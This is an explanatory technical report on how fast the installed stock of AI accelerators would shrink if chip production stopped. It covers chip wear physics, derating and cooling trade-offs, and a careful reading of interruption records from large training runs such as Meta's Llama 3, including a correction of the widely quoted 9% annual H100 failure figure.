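# How Fast Installed AI Chips Would Be Lost if New Supply Stopped

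## Chip attrition and the supply cut-off scenario

Companies train and run modern AI models on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The term includes the chip's attached memory. The installed base is all the accelerators in working service at a given time. It is large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total deliveries at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 GPU, about 10^15 operations a second. The installed base is also young, because total deliveries grow several-fold every year or two.

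Attrition is the loss of usable capacity from the installed base through failure, wear or obsolescence. New deliveries normally far exceed it, but it would matter a great deal in a supply cut-off, when production of new accelerators stops and owners cannot replace their chips with new ones.

Accelerators work in groups. A server, or node, is a single computer that typically holds eight accelerators, and a cluster is a set of servers connected by a fast network. A training run is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, by repeatedly adjusting them to fit data. A frontier training run is one of the largest of its time, measured by number of operations.

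A large training run needs far more than one chip. Meta sustained 41% of peak speed when training its Llama 3.1 405B model, according to Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*. At that rate, one H100 would need almost eight centuries to complete 10^25 operations, while the 16,384 H100s that Meta used would need about seventeen days. One chip also has too little memory. Epoch AI calculates that the model's state during training takes up 4,860 gigabytes, enough to fill more than sixty H100s at 80 gigabytes each.

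The chips also have to work in sync. Each one calculates parameter changes from its own share of the data, and the next step cannot begin until they have all pooled their results. In standard training, a single failed chip therefore stops the whole cluster, which has to restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports that a run of that size at Meta has a failure about every 18 minutes and takes up to 10 minutes to recover, which leaves 44% of the time for training. The paper's method divides the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, so that healthy groups can continue while a damaged one restarts. This raises the share to 80%, but each group still needs all its chips working at once.

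### How capacity disappears

A chip can fail permanently, or it can keep running but become slower or unreliable. It can also become obsolete, meaning its owner retires it in working order because newer chips do the same work better or more cheaply.

Chips that become slow or unreliable are hard to classify as either lost or working. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that moves data between accelerators, uses the term "gray failures" for parts that still function at reduced speed. In a synchronized run, every other chip has to wait for the slow one. Other chips keep their speed but produce wrong numbers. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven servers with such faults, and single investigations took up to several days. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 servers, each with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, on which a group of companies trained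 a model called Solar Open. The operators suspected certain servers of slowing the job and assigned them single-server work instead. Such servers are lost to the large run but remain available for smaller tasks.

Of these losses, only obsolescence depends on new supply. Failure and degradation depend on the condition of the chip itself and would continue without it. Owners retire working chips to free limited power and space for better ones, so they would lose that reason if better chips stopped arriving. Running costs alone would seldom make them retire a chip. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) cites an estimate of about $1,000 a year for an H100's electricity, compared with more than $15,000 a year in rent at $2 an hour. Where power is short, it would go first to the newer chips already in service, and some old ones might sit idle, but they would still be available.

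*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, makes the common claim that AI chips typically have a lifecycle of only a few years, and infers that chips already sold have a fairly short-term effect on AI capacity. If chips break after a few years, a production halt would empty data centers on roughly that schedule. If owners instead replace working chips because they prefer newer ones, a halt would lead them to keep the old chips longer.

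### Interruption, reset, repair and replacement

Operators' records mix events of very different weight, so these four words need fixed meanings.

An interruption is an event that stops a computing job, whether or not any hardware is permanently lost. On November 17, 2025, a memory error on one server of the Solar Open cluster stopped a session that had run for 165 hours. Nvidia prescribes restarting the program after an error of that type.

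A reset is a restart of the chip or its server that clears a fault. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault in a GPU's control processor that left the GPU inoperable on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Staff let the other jobs on the server finish and then rebooted it, which was enough to fix the problem. The server was out of service for 23 hours.

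A repair is physical work that returns the same equipment to service. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping models running through hardware faults, cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in IBM clusters. Many of these failures required repair by the vendor. If all of them had been permanent, IBM would have lost between a fifth and nearly half of the clusters' hardware each year.

A replacement means physically removing a failed accelerator and installing another. On November 17, the Solar Open operators replaced a GPU that its server could no longer detect. Over the preceding weeks, 254 rows of the GPU's memory had failed and been swapped for spare rows, which Nvidia builds into its chips for this purpose. The GPU had never logged the kind of error that stops a job.

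In the Solar Open cluster, interruptions far outnumbered reported GPU replacements. Over 55 days, Lablup counted 23 runs that ended abnormally and 21 failures of individual servers across 14 downtimes. It describes one GPU replacement but gives no total. The cluster's 504 GPUs accumulated about 76 GPU-years in that time, so there were roughly 30 abnormal endings and 1.3 reported replacements a year per 100 GPUs. A single replacement is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 7 a year per 100 GPUs, and other replacements may have gone unmentioned. Some of the 23 endings were also the operators' own decisions. Still, the gap is wide, partly because failed servers can return to service. One server failed on October 20, November 9 and November 29, and went back to training in between. Treating each failure as a lost machine would count this server three times.

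Epoch AI's figure of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours can be misread in the same way. It comes from interruptions to Meta's Llama run, as does the often-quoted 9% annual failure rate for H100s. Epoch AI applies its figure to a hypothetical cluster of a million GPUs and gets 20 server failures an hour. If these failures were permanent, the cluster would lose almost two-thirds of its 125,000 servers within nine months. Epoch AI reasonably assumes instead that a working server replaces each failed one within a day or so, and finds that 480 spares are enough. In a cut-off, those replacements would have to come from resetting and repairing failed servers.

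### Failure rates and survival curves

The annual failure rate is the share of units that fail in a year of operation. Its meaning depends on what counts as a failure, and the relevant failure for how fast a stock of chips shrinks is permanent loss. The hazard rate is the chance that a unit that has survived so far fails in the next short period. The survival curve, S(t), is the share of a group of units still working at age t.

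The simplest model supposes that a fraction f of the survivors fails every year, regardless of age. After one year 1 − f of the group remains, after two years the same fraction of that remainder, and so on:

S(t) = (1 − f)^t

with t in years. This is the constant-hazard formula. An equivalent form is S(t) = e^(−λt), where the hazard rate λ equals −ln(1 − f). When the hazard h varies with age, the exponent becomes the hazard accumulated up to age t: S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

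| Annual rate of permanent failure | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 90% | 82% | 34 years |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 14 years |
| 9% | 75% | 62% | 39% | 7 years |

At an annual loss rate of 2%, most installed chips would still be working after a decade, while at 9% about six in ten would be gone. Counting temporary interruptions as permanent failures can easily raise an estimate from 2% to 9% or more.

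The hazard rate of hardware rarely stays constant, and often follows a bathtub curve with age. It starts high because of manufacturing defects and bad installation, stays low and flat through the middle years, when failures are more or less random, and climbs as the hardware wears out. There is some evidence of the early phase in AI chips. Epoch AI mentions a break-in period of elevated failures and chose Meta's cluster for its estimate because those H100s were past it. *SIGMA* (2025), a paper on training with newly introduced accelerators, records frequent disruptions, although some of the errors it lists came from software rather than worn or defective chips. The wear-out phase is much harder to observe because the stock of AI chips is growing so fast that it consists mostly of chips only a year or two old.

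After a supply cut-off, the average age of installed chips would rise by about a year every year, because no new chips would arrive to lower it. Loss rates measured in new clusters would be too high for chips that had already survived the early period when failures are more common. Rates measured in mid-life, when failures are roughly constant, would be too low for chips in their eighth year if wear-out had begun by then.

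### The cut-off and its variants

Production could stop by accident or by design. An accidental halt is worrying because TSMC, in Taiwan, does nearly all leading-edge chip fabrication and packaging, and two of the three main memory makers are South Korean. When war largely closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, cutting off a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and around a third of its helium, Epoch AI judged that AI chip production would probably continue, since chipmakers could outbid other buyers for both. It also expected existing data centers to keep running. Production is concentrated enough that a deliberate halt also looks practicable. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states might enforce an AI agreement, points out that there are only a handful of fabs (chip factories), packaging plants, memory producers and suppliers of the most advanced lithography machines. The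 treaty proposal keeps a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback in case monitoring fails.

The halt may be total or partial, and China already faces a partial one. AsiaOne's *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported in November that TSMC had suspended some advanced orders from Chinese chip designers. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay, considers a war that takes out Taiwan's factories while TSMC's Arizona plant, Intel and the Chinese fabs survive. Chip production would nearly stop only if each side then disabled the other's plants, in which case the larger existing American stock might decide who was ahead. The essay quotes estimates of the recovery time that range from 20 months for other firms to catch up with TSMC to perhaps 15 years of depressed microprocessor output.

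Spare parts also affect how many chips stay usable, since without them a failed power supply could idle eight healthy accelerators. In the Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs, GPU memory faults caused 23% of interruptions, storage drives caused 4%, and network switches and cables caused 5%. Makers of ordinary computer parts could keep supplying drives, switches and cables.

Some chips have been made but not yet installed. In May 2026, *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described chip production as a binding constraint on the AI buildout, which would suggest that few chips were sitting unused. By October, Bryant's *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (2026) described data centers delayed by late permits and shortages of equipment and labor, and TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout*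 (2026) reported that Amazon was allegedly receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks a month, some for sites without electricity. 卜's *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*, a Chinese summary of Bryant's column, puts AI companies' assets not yet in service at nearly $350 billion, of which chips are presumably only a part. Such a reserve would also let obsolescence continue for a while after new supply stopped, since owners could use its newer chips to replace older ones in existing data centers.

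The main case from here on is a total, worldwide halt, with ordinary spare parts still on sale and no accelerators beyond those already delivered. The halt is total because even a little continued production could offset attrition. If the stock had doubled in the year before the halt, that year's output would equal half the stock, and a tenth of that output would be enough to replace annual losses at a permanent failure rate of 5%. The effect of a partial halt would therefore depend largely on how much the surviving factories produced. Ordinary parts stay available because a halt in advanced chips gives nobody a reason to stop making cables. The main case leaves out undelivered chips because a reserve would mostly postpone the decline. A reserve worth a tenth of the stock, for example, would cover about two years of losses at 5%. Delivered chips count as installed from the first day. This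 slightly overstates the number installed, but it matches Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the data behind its estimate of the stock, which covers chips delivered and ready for use, whether or not they are online.

How fast the stock would shrink and how long frontier progress could last on what was left are both open questions, and the answers may differ a good deal. Even if no chips were lost, the stock would stop growing, and growth in computing power has driven much of the growth in frontier training runs. But Salpekar and colleagues put recent large runs at 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs, around 1% of 15 million H100-equivalents, so a developer might enlarge its runs for some time by taking chips from other work, even while the total fell.

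## How continuous operation wears out an accelerator

How fast the number of installed chips would fall depends partly on whether they begin to wear out while their owners still need them. Random failures would remove chips gradually, but wear-out could remove many within a short period because so many are of similar age. Several physical processes cause wear, and they respond differently to heat, voltage, current and temperature changes.

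### Heat

Much of the wear in a chip consists of atoms shifting out of place or chemical bonds breaking. Each such event needs a certain amount of energy, the activation energy E_a, and it happens more often when the material is hotter. The Arrhenius acceleration factor compares the speed of a process at two temperatures:

AF = exp[(E_a / k) × (1/T_low − 1/T_high)]

AF is how many times faster the process runs at T_high than at T_low. Both temperatures are in kelvin, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. *GreenDynaMix* (2026), a paper on controlling GPU temperatures while language models run, uses an activation energy of 0.7 eV for wear in chips. With that value, the comparison between 85 °C (358.15 K) and 65 °C (338.15 K) goes as follows:

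- E_a / k = 0.7 / 0.00008617 ≈ 8,124
- 1/338.15 − 1/358.15 ≈ 0.0001651
- 8,124 × 0.0001651 ≈ 1.34
- e^1.34 ≈ 3.8

The process runs about 3.8 times slower at 65 °C, so damage that would ruin a part in five years at the higher temperature would take about nineteen.

Accelerators of the same model can run at temperatures more than 20 °C apart. *Cooling Matters* (2025) compared two H100 servers under heavy load and found that the air-cooled GPUs reached 72 °C while the liquid-cooled ones stayed between 41 and 50 °C. By the same formula, heat-driven wear would be five to ten times slower in the liquid-cooled server. An estimate of an H100's lifespan is therefore of little use without the operating temperature.

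### Metal wires

The transistors in a chip receive power and exchange signals through microscopic copper wires. When a large current flows through a wire for a long time, the moving electrons push copper atoms along with them, a process called electromigration. Atoms leave one end of the wire, where a void can open, and pile up at the other (Sapatnekar 2026, *Toward Accurate, Large-scale Electromigration Analysis and Optimization in Integrated Systems*). The void raises the wire's resistance, and engineers usually count a wire as failed once its resistance has risen by 10%. The circuits beyond the void receive less voltage and may start to make errors. Eventually the wire breaks, or the displaced metal touches a neighboring wire and causes a short circuit.

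The standard estimate of how long a wire lasts is Black's equation:

t₅₀ = (A / jⁿ) × exp(E_a / kT)

Here t₅₀ is the typical time to failure, j is the current density (current per unit of the wire's cross-section), T is the temperature in kelvin, and A is a constant that engineers fit to test results. For copper, *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), a review of reliable chip design, gives an exponent n between 1 and 2 and an activation energy between 0.8 and 1.2 eV. Halving the current density would thus make a wire last two to four times as long, and cooling it from 85 to 65 °C roughly five to ten times as long.

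The wires that deliver power are the most exposed to this damage because their current always flows the same way. In signal wires the current reverses, and the reverse flow undoes part of the damage. But power wires form a grid with many parallel paths, so a chip can keep working after some of them have failed.

Black's equation is also only approximate for real chips, because engineers calibrate it on single straight wires, while real wires have several connected segments. Sapatnekar cites measurements in which a segment with less current broke before its neighbor with more. Designers still rely on the equation, mostly to calculate the highest current density that meets a chosen product lifetime and a tolerable share of failed wires. A chip's wires should therefore last at least as long as its maker intended, but makers do not publish lifetime curves for today's AI chips.

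### Transistors and insulating layers

A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage on its control terminal (the gate) passes a threshold. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators*, model two processes that raise this threshold with age. In bias temperature instability, charges become stuck in the gate's insulating layer while the gate holds a steady voltage. Some escape when the voltage is removed, so the transistor partly recovers. In hot carrier injection, fast-moving charges hit the insulator while the transistor is switching, and the transistor does not recover from this damage. Higher voltage speeds up both processes.

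Transistors switch more slowly as they age. If a signal arrives after the clock ticks, the circuit produces a wrong number. Makers prevent this by running the clock slower than a new chip could manage, or by raising the supply voltage as the chip ages. Xie and colleagues simulated the second method over ten years on an AI accelerator circuit. The voltage rose from 0.90 to 1.02 volts, and each increase restored the speed but also made the circuit age faster. Since switching power grows with the square of the voltage, the same work would take about 28% more switching power by the end.

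That is a real drawback, but the chip would still be running. Neural networks also tolerate small arithmetic errors. In a simulation by Xie and colleagues, allowing a language model to lose up to 0.5% of its accuracy meant the voltage could be raised later, which reduced aging by up to 46% in one type of transistor and 31% in the other. An owner who could not buy new chips could do the same, or simply lower the clock speed. The simulation assumed an older manufacturing process than current accelerators use and an ambient temperature of 25 °C, so it may understate the aging of a hot GPU.

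Leaving a chip idle does not fully protect it from aging. According to *Asymmetric Transistor Aging Under Thermal Gradients* (2026), busy parts of a chip age because they are hot, while idle parts age because their transistors hold the same voltage for long periods. In *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update*, Hannaford reports for Intel that high voltage and temperature aged a clock circuit in two generations of desktop processors, making computers unstable. One of the four causes was control software that requested too much voltage, especially when the processor was lightly loaded. Intel issued updates that lowered the voltage. Accelerators of one model also share control software, so a similar mistake could age a whole generation early.

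The insulating layers can also fail outright. The gate insulator is extremely thin, and the strong electric field across it creates defects at random places. Once enough defects line up, they form a conducting path through the insulator, and the transistor short-circuits. Voltage is the main driver of this process, called dielectric breakdown, and heat speeds it up. Unlike the gradual slowing of transistors, this failure can happen with little warning.

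### Solder joints and stacked memory

Solder attaches the chip to its package and the package to the circuit board. The chip, package and board expand by different amounts when they warm up. *Modern Trends in Microelectronics Packaging Reliability Testing* (Bender, Bernstein and Boning, 2024) describes how switching a device on and off therefore shears the solder joints back and forth until they crack. A cracked joint has a higher resistance and may make contact only some of the time, so the first sign is often an intermittent error. The number of cycles a joint survives falls steeply as the temperature swing grows.

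*The role of microstructure in the thermal fatigue of solder joints* describes a test that cycled 32 chip packages between 0 and 100 °C, with ten-minute pauses at each extreme. The characteristic life, by which about 63% of a group has failed, was 7,286 cycles, or about 200 days of continuous testing. These were ordinary packages with 84 connections each, far smaller and simpler than an AI accelerator.

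High-bandwidth memory, the memory inside an accelerator's package, is harder to protect. Each unit is a stack of memory chips, with 8 to 12 layers in recent stacks (Do, Wee and colleagues, 2026, *Thermal Management and Reliability Engineering of Advanced HBM Packages*). Vertical copper wires run through the layers, and tiny solder balls called microbumps, less than 40 micrometers apart, connect one layer to the next. Heat from the middle of the stack has to cross many layers to escape, and the neighboring processor adds more heat. Current also crowds into the edge of each microbump, where electromigration can open voids. A void forces the current through less metal, which heats up and makes the void grow faster. Similarly, a gap between two layers traps heat, which widens the gap. Spare memory rows can replace individual bad cells, but a broken connection can affect much more of the stack.

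Tests on such connections use high currents and temperatures to get results quickly. Bender and colleagues cite an experiment that stressed solder joints at 125 °C and 14,200 amperes per square centimeter. In another experiment, researchers fitted Black's equation to solder and found n = 1.8 and an activation energy of 0.8 eV, so halving the current would make a joint last about 3.5 times longer. But current densities are rising, which shortens joint life. According to *Enhancing Electromigration Lifetime Through Controlled Reduction of Bismuth Content*, bumps are shrinking toward less than 10 micrometers across, which brings current densities to around 10,000 amperes per square centimeter, not far below the 14,200 in the older stress test.

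Future memory may use direct copper-to-copper bonds instead of solder. *In Situ Atomic-Scale Investigation of Electromigration Behavior in Cu–Cu Joints* reports that these joints started with very low resistance but deteriorated under current along the surface where the two pieces of copper met. If supply stopped soon, most installed memory stacks would still be soldered.

### From test results to years of service

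Chip makers normally put samples through standard tests before selling a chip. Bender and colleagues' review lists 1,000 hours at 150 °C and 1,000 cycles between −65 and 150 °C as typical tests. Each test uses 45 units from each of three production lots, and the maker expects no failures.

Passing the test gives little information about lifetime. Even if none of 135 units fails, the true failure rate under those conditions could be as high as about 2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The result also doesn't show when the other 98% would fail.

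Converting test hours into years of normal use adds further uncertainty. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, 1,000 hours at 150 °C corresponds to about 14 years at 65 °C, but with 0.6 eV it corresponds to about 7 years, and with 0.8 eV to about 28. The formula also assumes that the harsh test causes the same kind of damage as normal use, which is not always true. Bender and colleagues mention humidity tests that caused many failures at 130 °C and almost none at 85 °C.

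The physics is therefore much better for comparing two ways of running a chip than for predicting when it will fail. *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* (Shilov) reports an unnamed Google architect's claim that busy GPUs last only one to three years, which the physics can neither confirm nor refute. Wear that fast would mean makers had left very thin design margins or operators were running chips well outside their intended conditions. Both are possible, as Intel's case shows.

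### Steady load and repeated stops

Running a chip continuously at full load makes some parts wear faster and others slower. Transistors and wires wear with the time they spend hot and under voltage and current. *GreenDynaMix* weights the acceleration factor (the relative rate of wear) at each temperature by the share of time a chip spends there. By this method, a chip that spends equal time at 85 and 65 °C wears about 63% as fast as one that is always at 85 °C. Some transistors can also recover during breaks in the load.

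Temperature changes wear out solder joints, so the joints last longer if the load never stops. *Cross-Layer Analysis of Thermal Tuning Stalls in Wafer-Scale Optical Interconnects* (2026) includes a measurement in which 60-second bursts of load moved an H100's temperature by 33.5 °C. In a formula from Bender and colleagues' review, developed for tin-lead solder, life is inversely proportional to the square of the temperature swing. Applied to the test of 32 packages, it converts a life of 7,286 cycles of 100 °C to about 65,000 cycles of 33.5 °C. At one stop a day, the joints would last well over a century. A stop every 18 minutes, the failure interval that Salpekar and colleagues reported for a run on 100,000 GPUs, would use up those cycles in a little over two years.

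This estimate is very rough. Joints are farther from the heat than the sensor on the chip, so they would cool less during a short pause. But accelerators have large packages, and joints far from the center of a package stretch more. Still, the estimate suggests that very large synchronized runs could wear out joints, because one failure cools every chip in the cluster. Letting healthy groups of GPUs continue while a damaged group restarts, as in Salpekar and colleagues' method, would keep most GPUs from cooling and reheating.

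### Derating

Derating means running a chip at lower power, voltage or clock speed than it allows. This reduces heat, current and usually voltage, and the chip's temperature drops less when it stops. How much derating slows the chip depends on the workload.

Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, measured the speed of H100 GPUs at power limits from 200 watts to the normal maximum of 700. In large matrix multiplications, the main operation in AI training, raising the limit from 500 to 600 watts added only about 10% to the speed, as did raising it from 600 to 700. A chip limited to 500 watts would therefore be about a sixth slower than one at full power. In work that mostly moves data to and from memory, the H100 kept its full speed even at 200 watts.

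Nobody has published a long test of how much longer chips last at lower power, so the gain has to be calculated. Suppose an air-cooled chip runs at 72 °C at 700 watts in 30 °C air, and its temperature above the air falls in proportion to power. At 500 watts it would run at about 60 °C, and heat-driven wear would be about 2.3 times slower. The lower current and voltage would slow wear further, and joints would survive about twice as many stops.

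In a cut-off, however, derating that slows chips by a sixth would immediately remove as much capacity as two years of permanent failures at 9% a year, or more than nine years at 2%. If most failures came from manufacturing defects and accidents, derating would prevent few of them. Strong derating makes sense mainly for owners who have reason to think their chips are close to wearing out.

Mild derating is a better trade-off. *Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles* (Narayanaswamy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes settings for Nvidia's B200 that save up to 15% of the energy while keeping more than 97% of the performance. On the assumptions above, 15% less power would lower the temperature by about 6 °C and slow heat-driven wear by a factor of about 1.5. Losing 3% of performance would reduce total computing capacity by as much as four months of failures at 9% a year.

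Setting an accelerator's power limit too low can waste energy. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) tested Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs on a language model answering one request at a time. The cards drew only about 420 watts each without a limit, and limiting them to 400 watts did not slow the model. At 300 watts, the model ran 3.1 times slower and used 2.5 times as much energy per unit of text.

Better cooling can lengthen a chip's life without slowing it down. In *Cooling Matters*, liquid-cooled H100s ran cooler than air-cooled ones and were about 17% faster in a stress test. An owner with enough time and equipment might therefore do better to improve the cooling than to slow the chips down, although the pumps and pipes used for liquid cooling can also fail.

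### The parts around the chip

Voltage regulators convert a server's power supply to the low voltage the chip needs. AI work strains them because the chip's demand for power changes within a fraction of a millisecond. Jain, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *PACER*, measured AMD's MI300X, a GPU rated at 750 watts, and found that AI programs often pushed it above its rating. About 80% of these peaks were less than 1.2 times the rated power, and the highest reached 1.7 times. The specification they use as a guide allows twice the rated power, but only for 20 millionths of a second. Larger or longer peaks can damage regulators or start a fire if the protective controls fail. Those controls also slow the chip down, so performance rose by 3–12% when Jain and colleagues limited the peaks, partly by capping the clock speed.

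According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), power controls react to smoothed readings and miss the sharpest peaks, so stress can build up undetected. Power converters age in much the same ways as chips, through damaged insulation, metal fatigue and cracked solder. Standard tests alone do not reproduce the conditions converters face in use, according to *GaN Power Devices and Converter Architectures for AI Data Centers* (2026).

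Cooling parts also wear out. The bearings in fans and pumps wear down, and coolant loops can leak, corrode or clog. The paste that carries heat from the chip to its cooler can dry out or creep away from the surface, as Do and colleagues note, and the chip then runs hotter under the same load. Technicians can reverse this kind of aging by replacing the paste.

Connections between servers also deteriorate. Electrical contacts corrode or loosen, and the lasers in optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light for long cables, grow dimmer with age and heat. The resulting errors force the system to resend data, which slows a synchronized run.

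Even if ordinary spare parts stay on sale, as assumed here, a failed voltage regulator can idle a healthy accelerator chip. Manufacturers often solder regulators onto the same module as the chip, so the chip can't run until someone repairs the module.

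## Interruptions recorded during large training runs

No one can predict from physics when a chip will fail, so people who estimate how long accelerators last usually use records of large training runs. Operators keep these records in detail because one fault can stop thousands of chips and engineers need to find it quickly. But the records count stopped jobs, and much of the press coverage of failing AI chips treats stopped jobs as dead chips.

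### Meta's Llama 3 run

The main public record is in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 H100s and counted 466 interruptions in a 54-day period. It had planned 47 of them, for example to upgrade firmware or change the training data. The other 419 were unplanned and occurred once every 3.1 hours on average. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training jobs running through faults, gives a gap of 2.7 hours, which is roughly the average when all 466 interruptions are counted.

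Meta assigned each unplanned interruption to a cause:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
| GPU memory | 72 | 17% |
| Other GPU faults | 48 | 11% |
| Software | 56 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Other server parts | 21 | 5% |
| Communication timeouts of unknown origin | 7 | 2% |

"Other GPU faults" combines four of Meta's categories: on-chip memory, the control processor, heat contact and sensors, and silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong numbers without an error message.

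The shares here differ from Meta's because its paper contains an error. It prints 30.1% beside the 148 faulty-GPU events, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The same error lowers its total for GPU causes to 58.7%, but the counts give 268 events, or 64%. The counts are safer to use because they add up to exactly 419, while the printed percentages add up to only about 95%. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* repeated the 30.1%, as did other press accounts.

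Despite these interruptions, the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. It therefore lost less than 130 hours in 54 days, or under 17 minutes per interruption even if interruptions caused the whole loss. Meta also noticed that training ran 1–2% slower in the midday heat because the GPUs lowered their clock speeds.

### Where the 9% figure comes from

The often-quoted failure rate for H100s uses two lines of the table, faulty GPUs and GPU memory, which make 220 events together. Dividing by the number of chips and scaling from 54 days to a year gives

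(220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 9.1%

The arithmetic is correct, but the choice of which categories of interruption to count is somewhat arbitrary. Counting only the 148 faulty-GPU events would give an annual rate of 6.1%, counting all 268 GPU events would give 11.1%, and counting all 419 unplanned interruptions would give 17.3%.

Shilov presented the result as an annualized failure rate of the processors themselves and put the three-year rate at 27%, which is three times the annual 9%. The constant-hazard formula gives about 25%. TrendForce's *Datacenter GPUs May Have an Astonishingly Short Lifespan* (2024) repeated both of Shilov's numbers. By December 2025, a wire story on SpaceDaily attributed the rate to Meta, writing that its study "found an annual failure rate of 9 percent". Meta's paper gives no annual failure rate. Some of the confusion began with the word "failure", which Tom's Hardware's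 *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* used in its headline for what Meta had called interruptions. Data Center Dynamics kept Meta's term.

There are several reasons to think that far fewer than 220 chips were lost, and the clearest involves memory faults. After an uncorrectable memory error, a GPU switches to one of its spare memory rows. According to *From Detection to Recovery*, it needs replacing only after eight such switches in one memory bank. Most of the 72 memory interruptions could therefore have come from GPUs that returned to service.

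The faulty-GPU line is harder to interpret because Meta does not say what happened to the GPUs. Failures in the Solar Open cluster, the 504 B200s described earlier, give some idea of what may have happened. Its operators could use error codes from Nvidia's driver to trace ten failures to a specific server and time. The listed remedy for each code is to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server. Such a remedy may not last, as with the server that failed three times.

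Meta also reports that only three interruptions needed significant manual intervention, and automation handled the rest. That count may leave out GPUs that technicians replaced later. The cluster had about 24,000 GPUs and the run used at most 16,384, so software could presumably move the job to other servers without anyone repairing the faulty ones.

The 9% figure could also be too low. A GPU can fail permanently without stopping a job, as at Solar Open, where a server could no longer detect one of its GPUs. Some of the 48 events that the 9% leaves out may also have been permanent failures. These omissions are probably smaller than the overcount, so 9% is a reasonable pessimistic case for the first years of a chip's life but a poor central estimate.

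### Records from other clusters

Older runs stopped far more often. In 2022 Meta trained OPT-175B, an early open copy of the GPT-3 class of language models, on 992 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*, a 2024 survey, reports more than 40 interruptions in two weeks from hardware, infrastructure and outside causes. If each interruption had destroyed a GPU, Meta would have been losing about 105% of its GPUs a year. The survey also reports one or two GPU failures a week on the 384 GPUs that trained BLOOM, another early open model, and a failure every one or two days on more than 1,000 A100s at a data center called Acme.

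Meta later studied two of its research clusters for 11 months. They held roughly 24,000 A100s and ran a changing mix of jobs, whereas the Llama record covers a single run. *From Detection to Recovery* notes that failures became more frequent as the clusters grew, and *TrainMover* cites a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs. That is one failure per 8,100 GPU-hours, about six times the rate of the Llama run. If every failure destroyed a chip, this rate would imply a loss of 108% a year.

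Converting each record into GPU-hours per event makes the records easier to compare, although the definition of an event varies. Salpekar and colleagues reported a failure every 18 minutes in the 2026 Meta run on 100,000 GPUs, which is one failure per 30,000 GPU-hours.

| Run or cluster | GPUs in the job | Events counted | GPU-hours per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | All interruptions | About 8,000 |
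| Meta research clusters | 1,024 | Job failures | About 8,000 |
| Acme | Over 1,000 | Failures | At least 24,000–48,000 |
| Solar Open | 480 | Abnormal endings | About 27,000 |
| Meta's 2026 run | 100,000 | Failures | About 30,000 |
| BLOOM | 384 | GPU failures | 32,000–65,000 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | Unplanned interruptions | About 51,000 |

The sixfold spread mostly reflects how teams run their clusters and what they count, since A100s appear at both 8,000 and 24,000 or more. Newer chips show no clear advantage. Solar Open's B200s stopped nearly twice as often per GPU-hour as Meta's H100s, while the operators were still fixing software problems with a new product. The type of work also has an effect. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), the study of Acme, found that short jobs that test models rarely hit errors, possibly because they put less stress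 on the GPUs and the links between them.

The number of failures a company records can be very different from the number of chips that break, as it was at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, reports that a three-month ByteDance run on 9,600 GPUs spent 97% of its time on useful training. In the same period, the company's monitoring detected 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones, which is more than four per GPU and roughly one every three minutes. If each had stopped the run for even one minute, useful training would have been far below 97%, so most of these failures must have been harmless to the run or happened in other jobs. An earlier ByteDance run on more than 10,000 GPUs lasted several weeks and needed just over 100 recoveries.

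*From Detection to Recovery* reproduces a breakdown of failures by cause from Minder, a ByteDance monitoring system for clusters of about 1,500 servers with more than 10,000 GPUs. Server hardware faults made up 55.8% of failures, including GPU memory errors, which were 38.9% of the total. Software inside the servers caused 28.0%, and unreachable machines 6.0%. Only 2.0% involved a GPU disappearing from its server, the event that most resembles a dead chip, and even those GPUs sometimes return after a reboot.

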